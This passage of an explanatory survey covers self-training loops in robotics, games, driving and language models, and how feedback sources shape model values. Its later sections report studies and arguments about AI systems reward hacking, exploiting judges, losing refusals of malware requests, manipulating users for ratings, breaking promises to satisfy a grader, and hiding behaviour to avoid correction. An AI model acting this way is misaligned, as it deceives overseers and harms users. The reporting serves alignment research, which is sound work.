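In each round, the robot attempts the task and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these marks to estimate how many steps remain until success. The system then labels each action "positive" or "negative", depending on how much closer it brought the robot to success. The robot's model trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot performs the task, the researchers set the label to "positive". Failed attempts can therefore stay in the training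 data without teaching the robot to repeat them.

The robot made few attempts compared with the number of demonstrations. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds, each of 300 attempts, raised the number of items folded per hour by 50% without human corrections. For boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an expert could take over. The robot's output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In a stricter test, the robot had to leave a T-shirt's collar facing up, and after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time.

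The handling of old data still mattered, even with real results coming in. Amin and colleagues kept all the demonstrations and earlier attempts, and restarted training from the original pre-trained model in every round. They found that restarting helped prevent drift, though they think continuing from the latest model might also work. People also had to judge the attempts and reset the scene, so the robot did not improve entirely by itself.

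Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, replaced most of the human judging with the model's own estimates. Their model learned from human demonstrations to predict the number of steps left, d, from a camera image and a goal. A frozen copy then rewarded each action by

r = d(before) − d(after),

and counted the attempt as a success once d was close to zero.

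When robots pushed blocks to requested positions on a real table, their success rate rose from about 62% to about 87% in roughly 20 hours. The practice added only about 3% to the attempts in the full set of demonstrations, and one person could supervise three or four robots. Another test replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which tends to spin when pushed. Neither the policy nor the judge had trained on this task, but success still rose from about 63% to 85% in eight hours.

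This resembles a model checking its own answers, except that the judge receives a new camera image after every action. If a block misses its target, the image shows the miss regardless of what the model predicted. The camera supplies the outside information, which the model has to interpret.

The camera also limits what the judge can detect. In a simulated task, a robot had to push a peg into a socket, but none of its cameras could show whether the peg was fully in, so the researchers had to add a reward based on the simulator's record. They also found that continuing to train after success peaked could lower it, perhaps because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the judge's estimates.

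*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (November 2026), a survey, describes newer robot models that train on their own successful attempts. One of them transferred its skills to a two-armed robot it had never trained on, where it succeeded in 60% of real trials and the base model in none. It showed no measurable loss on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

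An agent with enough recorded experience can also train in imagination, without any live practice. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained their agent Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, including the players' mouse movements and key presses.

The world model learned to predict the next frames of video. The agent first learned to imitate the players and then practised inside the world model, starting each imagined run from a recorded situation. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it found a diamond in about seven (0.7%). Experienced players take about 20 minutes on average to find one. The agent made an iron pickaxe, which players need to mine diamonds, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for a policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model that only imitated the recordings.

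The previous version of the agent needed no human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that this version found diamonds by playing the live game for 100 million steps. Minecraft's rules are in its program code, but neither agent could read that code, so both had to learn the rules from observation. Dreamer 4 used recordings of human players in place of live play.

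Most of the recordings did not need to show which keys the players pressed. Hafner and colleagues compared world models trained with no action records, with all of them, and with only 100 hours of them. Using 100 hours of action records closed 85% of the gap between none and all on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. The model could learn how the game world behaves from the rest of the video, without action records.

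Keeping only successful recordings can provide better examples of skill but a less accurate record of the facts. For imitation, Hafner and colleagues used recordings in which players achieved one of the target tasks. They trained the world model's predictions on an unselected sample, because training on successes alone would have made it predict success too often.

Without live play, nothing corrects the world model's mistakes about situations that the recordings don't cover. Hafner and colleagues tested its accuracy by having a person try 16 tasks inside the model's simulation of the game, and 14 could be completed. But the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

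### Half an hour of human driving

In the Minecraft experiment, human play was mainly a way to learn about the game. For a self-driving car, human behaviour is itself one of the facts to be learned. A car could drive safely whether everyone kept to the left or to the right, but it has to learn which side other drivers use.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data a self-play system needs to learn such conventions. They trained a network to imitate human drivers in recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company. They then froze this network, which they call the anchor, and trained a new policy through self-play in a simulator where copies of the policy controlled all the road users.

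A driver earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training also penalised the policy for differing from the anchor, by minimising

self-play loss + 0.075 · D(τ‖π),

where τ is the anchor's distribution over actions, π is the policy's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each policy trained on 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

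The table shows results from 10,000 new scenes in which the policy drove one car and the other road users followed their recorded paths. The score is the share of drives that reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used for the anchor | Score | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
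| 10 minutes | 0.941 | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.968 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.973 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.976 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data reduced at-fault collisions by two-thirds but left the score almost unchanged, partly because the car left the road more often. The effect on driving style was clearer. Without human data, the policy rushed, finishing in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the policy trained with human data. It also cut through narrow gaps, and 23% of its at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% when human data was used.

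Imitation alone worked much less well. The 30-minute anchor scored 0.371 on its own. A stronger imitation model, trained on the full Waymo dataset of about 52 days of driving, scored 0.654, with at-fault collisions in 1.6% of drives. Most of the anchored policy's skill therefore came from self-play, while the human data added information about how people drive.

Cornelisse and colleagues also varied how many recorded scenes, which they call maps, the policy practised in. They tested the policies on 200 difficult scenes with many crossing paths. The table gives the score, with the at-fault collision rate in brackets.

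| Maps | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 (46.2%) | 0.425 (34.6%) | 0.361 (39.6%) |
| 100 | 0.598 (29.9%) | 0.722 (18.0%) | 0.658 (24.0%) |
| 1,000 | 0.868 (7.6%) | 0.897 (5.9%) | 0.886 (7.0%) |
| 10,000 | 0.891 (4.1%) | 0.926 (2.4%) | 0.906 (3.5%) |
| 50,000 | 0.908 (4.9%) | 0.931 (2.6%) | 0.935 (2.8%) |

The number of maps mattered much more than the amount of human driving. With up to 10,000 maps, policies with a three-hour anchor did worse than those with a 30-minute one. The reason is unclear. The margins of error are about as large as chance differences among the test drives alone would produce, so differences between training runs could explain some of the results.

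The claim that half an hour of data is enough needs qualifying, because each map includes a real road layout and the starting positions, speeds and destinations of real road users. The main experiments used up to 50,000 maps, taken from about 125 hours of recorded traffic. Even the policy trained with "no human data" therefore learned from where people drive, though not from how they steer or brake.

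The tests were also easier to run than real traffic, because a recorded driver cannot react. In another test, simple rules controlled the other cars and kept them at a safe distance. With 50,000 maps, the policies scored 0.893 without human driving data and 0.890 with either 30 minutes or three hours of it. This fits the idea that the human data mostly taught the policy about people, although 30 hours raised the score to 0.908.

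### Cooperation in Diplomacy and Overcooked

Earlier work on games explains why self-play can succeed at Go but fail at tasks that require cooperation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. Opponents who play unexpectedly can only hurt themselves. When players need to cooperate, unexpected behaviour can harm both of them.

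Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. An opponent's mistake in the competitive game raises the program's reward from the predicted 3 to 7, while a partner's mistake in the cooperative game lowers it from the predicted 8 to 1.

They then tested the idea in a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks share a kitchen and make soup. Programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of a human player. Programs trained with a separate human model did better. The researchers had recorded only about 16 games between people in each kitchen, and they built that model from just some of them. The pattern was similar but weaker with real people.

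Diplomacy, a board game about shifting alliances in Europe, provides a stronger test. In the version without messages, seven players have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes DORA, an earlier program that learned by self-play without human games. DORA became superhuman at a competitive two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the full game against programs that played like people. Self-play had not taught it the conventions that human players use.

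Starting from human games helped, but it was not enough, because self-play still led the program away from human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept a fixed model of human play in the program's objective throughout training. If τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose move a, and Q(a) is the estimated value of that move, the program chooses it with a probability proportional to

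τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ),

leaving out a term that shrinks during the calculation. A large λ keeps the program close to human play, and a small λ lets it pursue higher rewards. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the rarer move is worth one point more. With λ = 1 the program chooses the rarer move 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.25 it chooses it 86% of the time.

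The program modelled other players as staying closer to human habits than it did. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six people. The two versions had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. The tournament is better evidence than the driving study because the people could respond to what the programs did.

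But cooperation may not always require human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* program that trained with a range of conventions. In one kitchen, 25 people scored higher on average with it than with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). If a task allows only a few conventions, a program can train on enough of them to work with whichever one people use.

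A program trained with varied partners can still miss what a particular person wants. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), such a program added onions when a player planned to make tomato soup, which spoiled the order. Its training partners had used different conventions, but they had all been trying to make the highest-scoring soup.

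### Reasoning that people cannot easily read

Language has far more possible conventions than a small kitchen does. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that programs learning to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English. A language model that has already learned English is unlikely to invent a new language as easily, but it can still drift from what its readers expect.

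DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without giving it human examples of reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). But its reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially English and Chinese.

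The answer checker did not discourage mixing languages, because the language of the reasoning does not affect whether the answer is correct. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a more natural, conversational style and added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that this reward caused "a slight degradation" in performance but made the output easier to read.

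*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1-Zero itself generated some of the new examples and that human annotators corrected them. The model could learn from the corrections what readers can follow, although a machine had written most of the words. A reward for using one language can likewise teach a model a human preference without any human-written text.

### Data about people and text by people

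These results bring the human-text and outside-signal views closer together. When a system has to drive among people or write for them, their behaviour is part of the world it has to learn about, so data from people are measurements, like thermometer readings. Supporters of both views should expect a self-trained system to need such data, unless it can prepare for every likely convention.

Measurements of human behaviour don't have to be written by anyone. Waymo's recordings show where vehicles were ten times a second, without the drivers writing anything. The driving study therefore supports the claim that data about people is needed, which is weaker than the claim that human-written text is needed. It also gives no reason to think that a model needs human data to prove theorems.

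Human writing is direct evidence of how people use language, but second-hand evidence of facts about the world. A model could learn when a bridge opened from its plaque or from a machine-written summary of an encyclopedia article, but it would learn little from either about how people chat about bridges.

The small amount of human data in the driving study is also unlikely to be enough for language. Half an hour of driving contains many examples of braking, turning and giving way, and self-play can supply the rest of the skill. Half an hour of speech contains about 4,500 words, so most of the English vocabulary would be missing. A model cannot learn from self-play what people call a particular tool or which jokes they would find rude.

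The anchors in the driving and Diplomacy studies were fixed and remained useful throughout training, so these experiments do not show that a system needs new human data in every round. But a fixed record describes only certain people at a certain time. A car trained on Waymo's recordings would drive on the wrong side of the road in London, and a language model trained on old text will miss new slang. How often developers need fresh human data depends partly on how quickly the relevant behaviour changes.

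People may also change their behaviour in response to the models. Drivers who learn that self-driving cars always give way may start to pull out in front of them. New recordings would still accurately show how people drive, but they would no longer be independent of the model.

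## How the source of feedback shapes what a model values

A model's values, as we use the term, are the outcomes and kinds of behaviour it tends to favour when several are possible, whether or not it has feelings. A model can learn what people like from a record of human behaviour, but it may still favour something else.

### Where preferences enter the loop

Suppose a developer trains a programming assistant on its own output. Preferences can enter the loop at five points.

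| Entry point | Who usually sets it | Influence over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's text | Its writers, and the developer who selected it | Fades wherever later feedback favours one option, unless the text stays in the training data |
| Choice of tasks | The developer, users or a proposer model | Grows, because the model practises only these tasks |
| Verifier | The people who write the rules or tests | Builds up, because the same rules apply in every round |
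| Judge who picks among outputs | Users, paid raters or another model | Builds up, but can change direction if the judge's taste changes |
| Written principles | Usually the company | The wording lasts, but its effect can change if the developer retrains the model that applies it |

Some of these preferences are easy to overlook. If the tests measure speed but not readability, training will favour fast code even when it is hard to maintain, although no one decided that readability was unimportant. If all the tasks concern online shops, the assistant gets no practice at writing software for blind users. In self-play, the model's existing preferences can determine what it practises next.

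Small preferences in the feedback matter because the training loop applies them repeatedly. In experiments by Yi and colleagues, a biased verifier eventually drew every model to the verifier's "knowledge center". A judge's taste can similarly draw a model toward what the judge prefers.

### When users pick what the next model learns

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when people keep choosing the outputs that train the next model. Its main example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures.

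In their theory, the model produces K candidates, and a person picks candidate x with probability

e^r(x) / [e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)],

where the reward r(x) measures how much the person likes x. The next model trains only on the picks. If K is very large, the new probability of each output is its old probability times e^r(x), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The odds between two outputs therefore grow by a factor of e^(difference in reward) in every round.

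If two equally likely outputs have rewards that differ by 0.5, people mildly prefer the better one, and would pick it over the other only 62% of the time. Each round multiplies the better output's odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so its share rises from 50% to 62% after one round and 73% after two. After ten rounds the odds are about 148 to 1 and its share is over 99%, although people would still pick the other output 38% of the time.

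Original data can stop this. The table extends the example to loops in which part of each training set comes from the original, evenly divided data.

| Rounds | No original data | One-tenth original | Half original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 61% | 56% |
| 2 | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| 5 | 92% | 84% | 61% |
| 10 | 99% | 88% | 61% |
| Long run | 100% | 88% | 61% |

Choosing from only a few candidates slows the process but does not stop it. With four candidates and no original data, the first round would raise the share to 59% instead of 62%.

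Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without original data, the average of e^r rises in every round until it reaches the highest value available. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of e^r, and improvement eventually removes that variance. Only outputs that the first model could produce are available, and equally popular ones keep their original proportions, so the base model's text has some lasting influence, at least in theory. In a real loop with limited samples, chance would gradually disturb those proportions too, as it did with the coin.

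The process closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With many candidates, t rounds of picking give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round. Users who enlarge their favourite pictures may therefore be training a future model without knowing it.

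Ferbach and colleagues also tested the idea on small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated picker kept 2,500. When the picker preferred aeroplanes, the model eventually produced almost nothing else. When the picker preferred images that a classifier could label confidently, the ten kinds became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. A preference can therefore remove things that the picker never considered. When two-thirds of the training data were real photographs, the ten kinds stayed roughly equal, and the images still scored slightly higher on the picker's preference.

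### Pickers who cheat, disagree or change their minds

In practice, the people who pick outputs do not all want the same thing, and some may be dishonest. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If honest users have reward r and malicious users have reward s, the covariance of e^r and e^s measures whether the two groups tend to like the same outputs. The honest users' average reward is still guaranteed to rise if this covariance is positive or zero, but not if it is negative.

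The effect of a malicious preference depends on how strong it is as well as how many people hold it. Suppose a fifth of the pickers in our example prefer the less popular output. If they prefer it by the same margin of 0.5, the majority's favourite still takes over eventually, but with a margin of 2, the favourite levels off at about 62%. An honest minority with strong tastes could likewise keep an unpopular style from disappearing.

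Using the same ten kinds of image, Wei and Zhang ranked the kinds from most to least preferred, then reversed 20% of the comparisons. When they chose the reversals to do the most damage, the model ended up producing mainly the kinds that users liked least. Random reversals did less harm, though the results varied a lot between runs. Adding real photographs moved the model back towards the original mixture, but not towards what users wanted. Original data preserves the balance it contains, so it helps only if that balance is acceptable.

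Companies also select outputs before the public sees them. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) analyse a loop in which the model's owner and the public take turns selecting outputs. If the two share some favourites, only those survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive, and the public only chooses among them. The owner's advantage probably comes from how the loop is set up, since the owner's choices go directly into training while the public's join a shared dataset. If both sets of choices shaped the training data equally and there were many candidates, the output with the highest combined reward would survive.

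So far the pickers' tastes have stayed fixed. In Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, they drift towards whatever the model produces:

new taste = (1 − β) · old taste + β · average features of the new output,

where β sets how quickly people adapt. Without original data, almost any output can win if it starts with a large enough lead. The model produces more of it, people grow to like it and pick it more often, and eventually both settle on it. With a large enough share of original data in every round, the loop reaches the same stable outcome wherever it starts. Like drivers who adapt to self-driving cars, the pickers are no longer independent of the model.

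*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when models train on one another's outputs, adding more human-picked data to one model can make that same model fit its users' preferences less well. The added data changes what a second model learns from, and the second model's output then returns to the first. In a single isolated loop, more human picking always improved the fit.

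### Facts do not rank ends

Factual checks can't fully replace judges, even though judges are easily biased, because these checks can establish what is true and what works but not what is worth doing. A clinical trial may show that a drug extends life by three months and causes constant nausea. No further measurement of the drug will show whether the extra months are worth the nausea.

The same problem arises in a training loop. Suppose two programming assistants pass every test equally often, but one tends to protect users' privacy while the other collects as much data as it can. The tests do not cover privacy, so both receive the same reward. If training moves the first assistant towards the second's habits, the reward will not move it back, and it could remain an excellent programmer throughout. The shift could happen by chance or as a side effect of learning to pass more tests, since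 the same weights determine both how the assistant programs and how it treats privacy.

In Wei and Zhang's experiment, the model shifted towards the kinds of images that users liked least. The images did not get noticeably worse, so a check of image quality would have missed the change.

Learning what someone wants is different from wanting it too. This is a reply to the objection that people's preferences are themselves facts, which a model can learn by observing people. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queueing is a way to get it, but this is a reason to queue only for an observer who already wants ice cream or already wants to do what Ahmed does. Byrnes adds that hunters and soldiers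 also use their understanding of what others want, sometimes to kill them.

Another objection is that honesty and cooperation often work, so a system that learns from results should acquire them. It probably should, in situations where they benefit it. Byrnes replies that a system that cooperates in the 95% of cases where cooperating benefits it won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5%.

A third possibility is that there are moral facts and a sufficiently good reasoner would discover them. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that, if so, the ability to find these facts and be motivated by them would matter more than the instincts a system starts with. Even then, a training loop that rewards only proofs and working programs would give the system no obvious reason to act on what it found.

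Choosing which facts to reward also expresses a preference. Profit, exam results and carbon dioxide levels are measurable, but a person has to decide which of them an AI system should try to change, and in which direction.

### Rewards that people steer

Silver and Sutton recognise that a system pursuing one fixed measurement would not do whatever its users wanted, so they suggest letting people steer the reward. A neural network would receive information about both the user and the environment, and combine measurements into a single reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results.

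The proposal has two levels. At the lower level, the system learns by trial and error to increase the current reward. At the upper level, users report how satisfied they are, and the reward network adjusts how much each measurement counts. If the user's step count rises but the user is exhausted and unhappy, the network should give steps less weight. Silver and Sutton hope a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning this way.

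They prefer this to having experts judge an action before anyone has seen its results. An expert may reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar, which limits the system to strategies that experts already appreciate. They also argue that people could correct a bad reward gradually, much as they adjust the targets they set one another. A system told to make paperclips could change course when people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

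Byrnes thinks the plan would fail for a sufficiently capable system, because every measurement differs from what it is supposed to measure. A system could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or improve the Spanish results by bribing the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward only gives the system another measurement to manipulate, for instance by pressuring the user to give good ratings.

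Byrnes thinks the upper level does not solve this. Suppose the network can adjust the weights of 100 measurements, but every combination would lead to dangerous behaviour if a powerful system pursued it. Byrnes calls this set of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit", and choosing skilfully among them doesn't help.

Correction by trial and error works as long as people can notice bad behaviour and change the system. But a system that plans well could foresee that correction would interfere with its current goal, and might hide what it was doing until people could no longer intervene.

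There are several replies:

- **The system may not pursue the reward itself.** Training might instead produce a collection of habits and aversions, as it seems to in people. A participant in the discussion notes that most mathematicians would refuse a drug that merely made them feel they had solved a famous problem. Byrnes answers that a system could be equally ruthless whether it thought about its reward or had simply acquired ruthless habits.
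- **Developers could reward only short-term results.** This would remove much of the incentive for elaborate schemes. Byrnes agrees that it might help, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.
- **Developers could start from a model trained on human text.** Such a model learns to continue text as people do, so human behaviour becomes its own behaviour without any reward. Byrnes accepts that the apparent kindness of today's language models is some evidence of real kindness for this reason, but directs the objection at future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from rewards.

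The last reply does not settle the main disagreement, which depends on how much reward training a model can undergo before its inherited habits stop mattering. Byrnes's examples do not prove that every possible reward is dangerous, and Byrnes thinks a safe one probably exists. But Silver and Sutton do not explain how their upper level would resist manipulation. The models that learned to write "Certainly" to satisfy a flawed verifier show that even simple systems can exploit a gap between a reward and its purpose.

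### Judges that apply written principles

Another way to supply values is to write them down and have a model judge outputs by them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed this method at the AI company Anthropic. They started with a model that people had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and wrote 16 principles. The training had four steps:

1. The model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, up to four times.
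2. A pre-trained model learns from the rewritten answers.
3. The resulting model gives two answers to each harmful request, and another model judges which one better fits a randomly chosen principle.
4. A reward model learns from these judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to score well on it.

Models wrote most of the text. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests, and a model wrote the other 140,335. Models also wrote all the answers and made all 182,831 judgements about harm. People supplied 135,296 judgements about helpfulness, the principles and some worked examples.

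Human testers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues told the testers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones. The people whose judgements trained the other assistant were not told this, and they had often rewarded evasion.

With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. It had presumably learned which answers the reward model scored highly rather than what the principles meant. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, so people could correct the model by editing a few sentences instead of collecting thousands of new judgements.

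This method doesn't fit neatly into either the human-text view or the outside-signal view. Its principles are written by humans and come from outside the model, but they are very short. Under one of them, the model chooses the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A model can do that only if it has already learned how such people talk, which it did mainly from human text. The principles help it select from this knowledge.

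Bai and colleagues ran the process once, with a separate model as the judge. If a developer repeated it for many rounds, each time using the latest assistant as the judge, the model's interpretation of "ethical" and "polite" could drift even though the words stayed the same. Fresh human judgements would help detect such drift, or the lasting mistakes of a judge that is never updated.

Written principles also make it easier to see who is setting the values. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and think a wider group should revise them. A much longer successor, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is public and free to reuse. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes its definitions, examples and ranking of priorities, but notes that it generally puts Anthropic's interests before those of users.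 He also finds little in it about how Anthropic uses it in training, so outsiders can read the principles but can't tell how strongly they affect the model.

### What human writing teaches about values

The human-text view is most persuasive here. A sensor can record a heart rate or a payment, but not that a promise was unfair or an apology insincere. People write about such things constantly in court judgments, advice columns, novels and quarrels, often giving reasons. A model can learn from this writing what people think matters, including in situations that no rule covers.

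Human writing also contains cruelty, prejudice and flattery, and the basic training procedure doesn't mark them as faults. The writing available to developers can overrepresent some groups. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning, from the documentation of one widely used set of image ratings, that most of the raters came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

Defenders can reply that human writing also includes criticism of these faults. A collection of texts from the early nineteenth century would contain both defences of slavery and abolitionists' arguments against it.

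However, a model trained to predict the texts would learn to produce both views and would favour the more common one, even if it was wrong. Continuing to train on the texts would preserve the disagreement along with the moral knowledge. A developer who wanted the model to side with the abolitionists would still have to choose texts, judges or principles that favoured their view.

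## What has happened to the values of self-trained models

Nobody can read a model's values directly, so researchers infer them from its behavior, such as whether it refuses to write malware, keeps a promise, or picks the more cautious of two plans. Most studies so far cover only one of the points where preferences can enter a training loop, and several reproduce one part of a loop instead of running a whole one.

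### Loops that check answers by running code

In Absolute Zero, Python determines which answers earn a reward, and nobody tells the model how to behave. Zhao and colleagues published one passage of reasoning from the training that worried them. At step 132, while inventing an exercise, the Llama 3.1 8B model planned an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function". Its stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

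Much of this restates the proposer's instructions, which called for a program whose output would be hard to predict and described the exercise as an IQ test. The model added the sneer at humans itself, and the reward did not discourage it. But a single passage cannot show whether training made such remarks more common, or whether Llama had picked up the tone from its original training text.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested Absolute Zero's Qwen models more systematically by giving them harmful requests before and after self-training. HarmBench contains 400 such requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench more than 21,000. For these three tests, the table shows the percentage of replies that a judging model rated safe. The last column shows the percentage of 160 requests for malicious code that the model refused.

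| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested |
| General 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested |
| Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The 7B coder refused 50 of the 160 malware requests before training and one afterwards. Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves for 200 steps. They tested the two 7B models every ten steps and saw a gradual decline.

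This experiment tests the choice of tasks and the verifier. The exercises contained nothing openly harmful, but every one called for an answer, so the models practiced complying and never practiced refusing. They were also base models rather than assistants trained to refuse harmful requests, so any caution they had probably came from their original training text.

Part of the decline may have a less alarming explanation. A reply may count as safe because it is too confused to help anyone, so a model that gets better at following instructions could score worse without any change in its values. That might explain a fall of five points on HarmBench, but it hardly explains the loss of nearly all refusals.

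The results also don't show that self-made exercises caused the decline in safety, because Shao and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version of itself, not with a model trained on human-written exercises. Research they cite found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety too.

A short round of safety training reversed some of the damage. It raised the general 7B model's HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.75, a little below the original 64.0.

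Selecting for performance can reduce refusals even if the model's weights never change. In another test, a program repeatedly rearranged the steps a fixed model followed to solve coding problems, to find the arrangement that solved the most. It selected one in which the model wrote three solutions and then chose among them. Refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step could favour a more detailed solution even when it was more harmful.

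### Learning what the grader wants

User ratings, a kind of judge, can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that could look up its past conversations and their ratings. Its behaviour on ten test queries was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Here too the weights stayed the same, and the agent learned only from its records.

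When training does change the weights, another risk is that a habit learned on one kind of task will spread to others. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, reports that training on open reward hacking made models more likely to act against their developers' intentions on prompts unlike those used in training.

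Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) review this result in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and say that models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer's instructions during training explicitly allow the shortcut. The model may still take the shortcut and earn the same reward, but it is no longer disobeying instructions, so the reward is less likely to teach it to disobey. Højmark and colleagues note that undesirable behaviour can still spread.

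Their own study asks whether a model follows its grader or the people it works for. This is hard to measure because the two usually want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them in three steps:

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing an imaginary situation. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round.
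2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership prefer, never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. In one task, the model had made a promise to its supervisor and could finish its work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each version did so.

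| Version | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader changed the odds that it would break a promise by a factor of about two in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version was very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test under those conditions would have made it look trustworthy.

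The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less over the run. The model had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically, not to documents in general.

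The promise experiment compares only two points in one training run, and its documents had side effects. Both early copies broke the promise less often than the early version did before it was given any documents, presumably because they contained so much about honesty. Some models also recognised the conflict as a test. Even so, a second experiment supports the link with reward hacking. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

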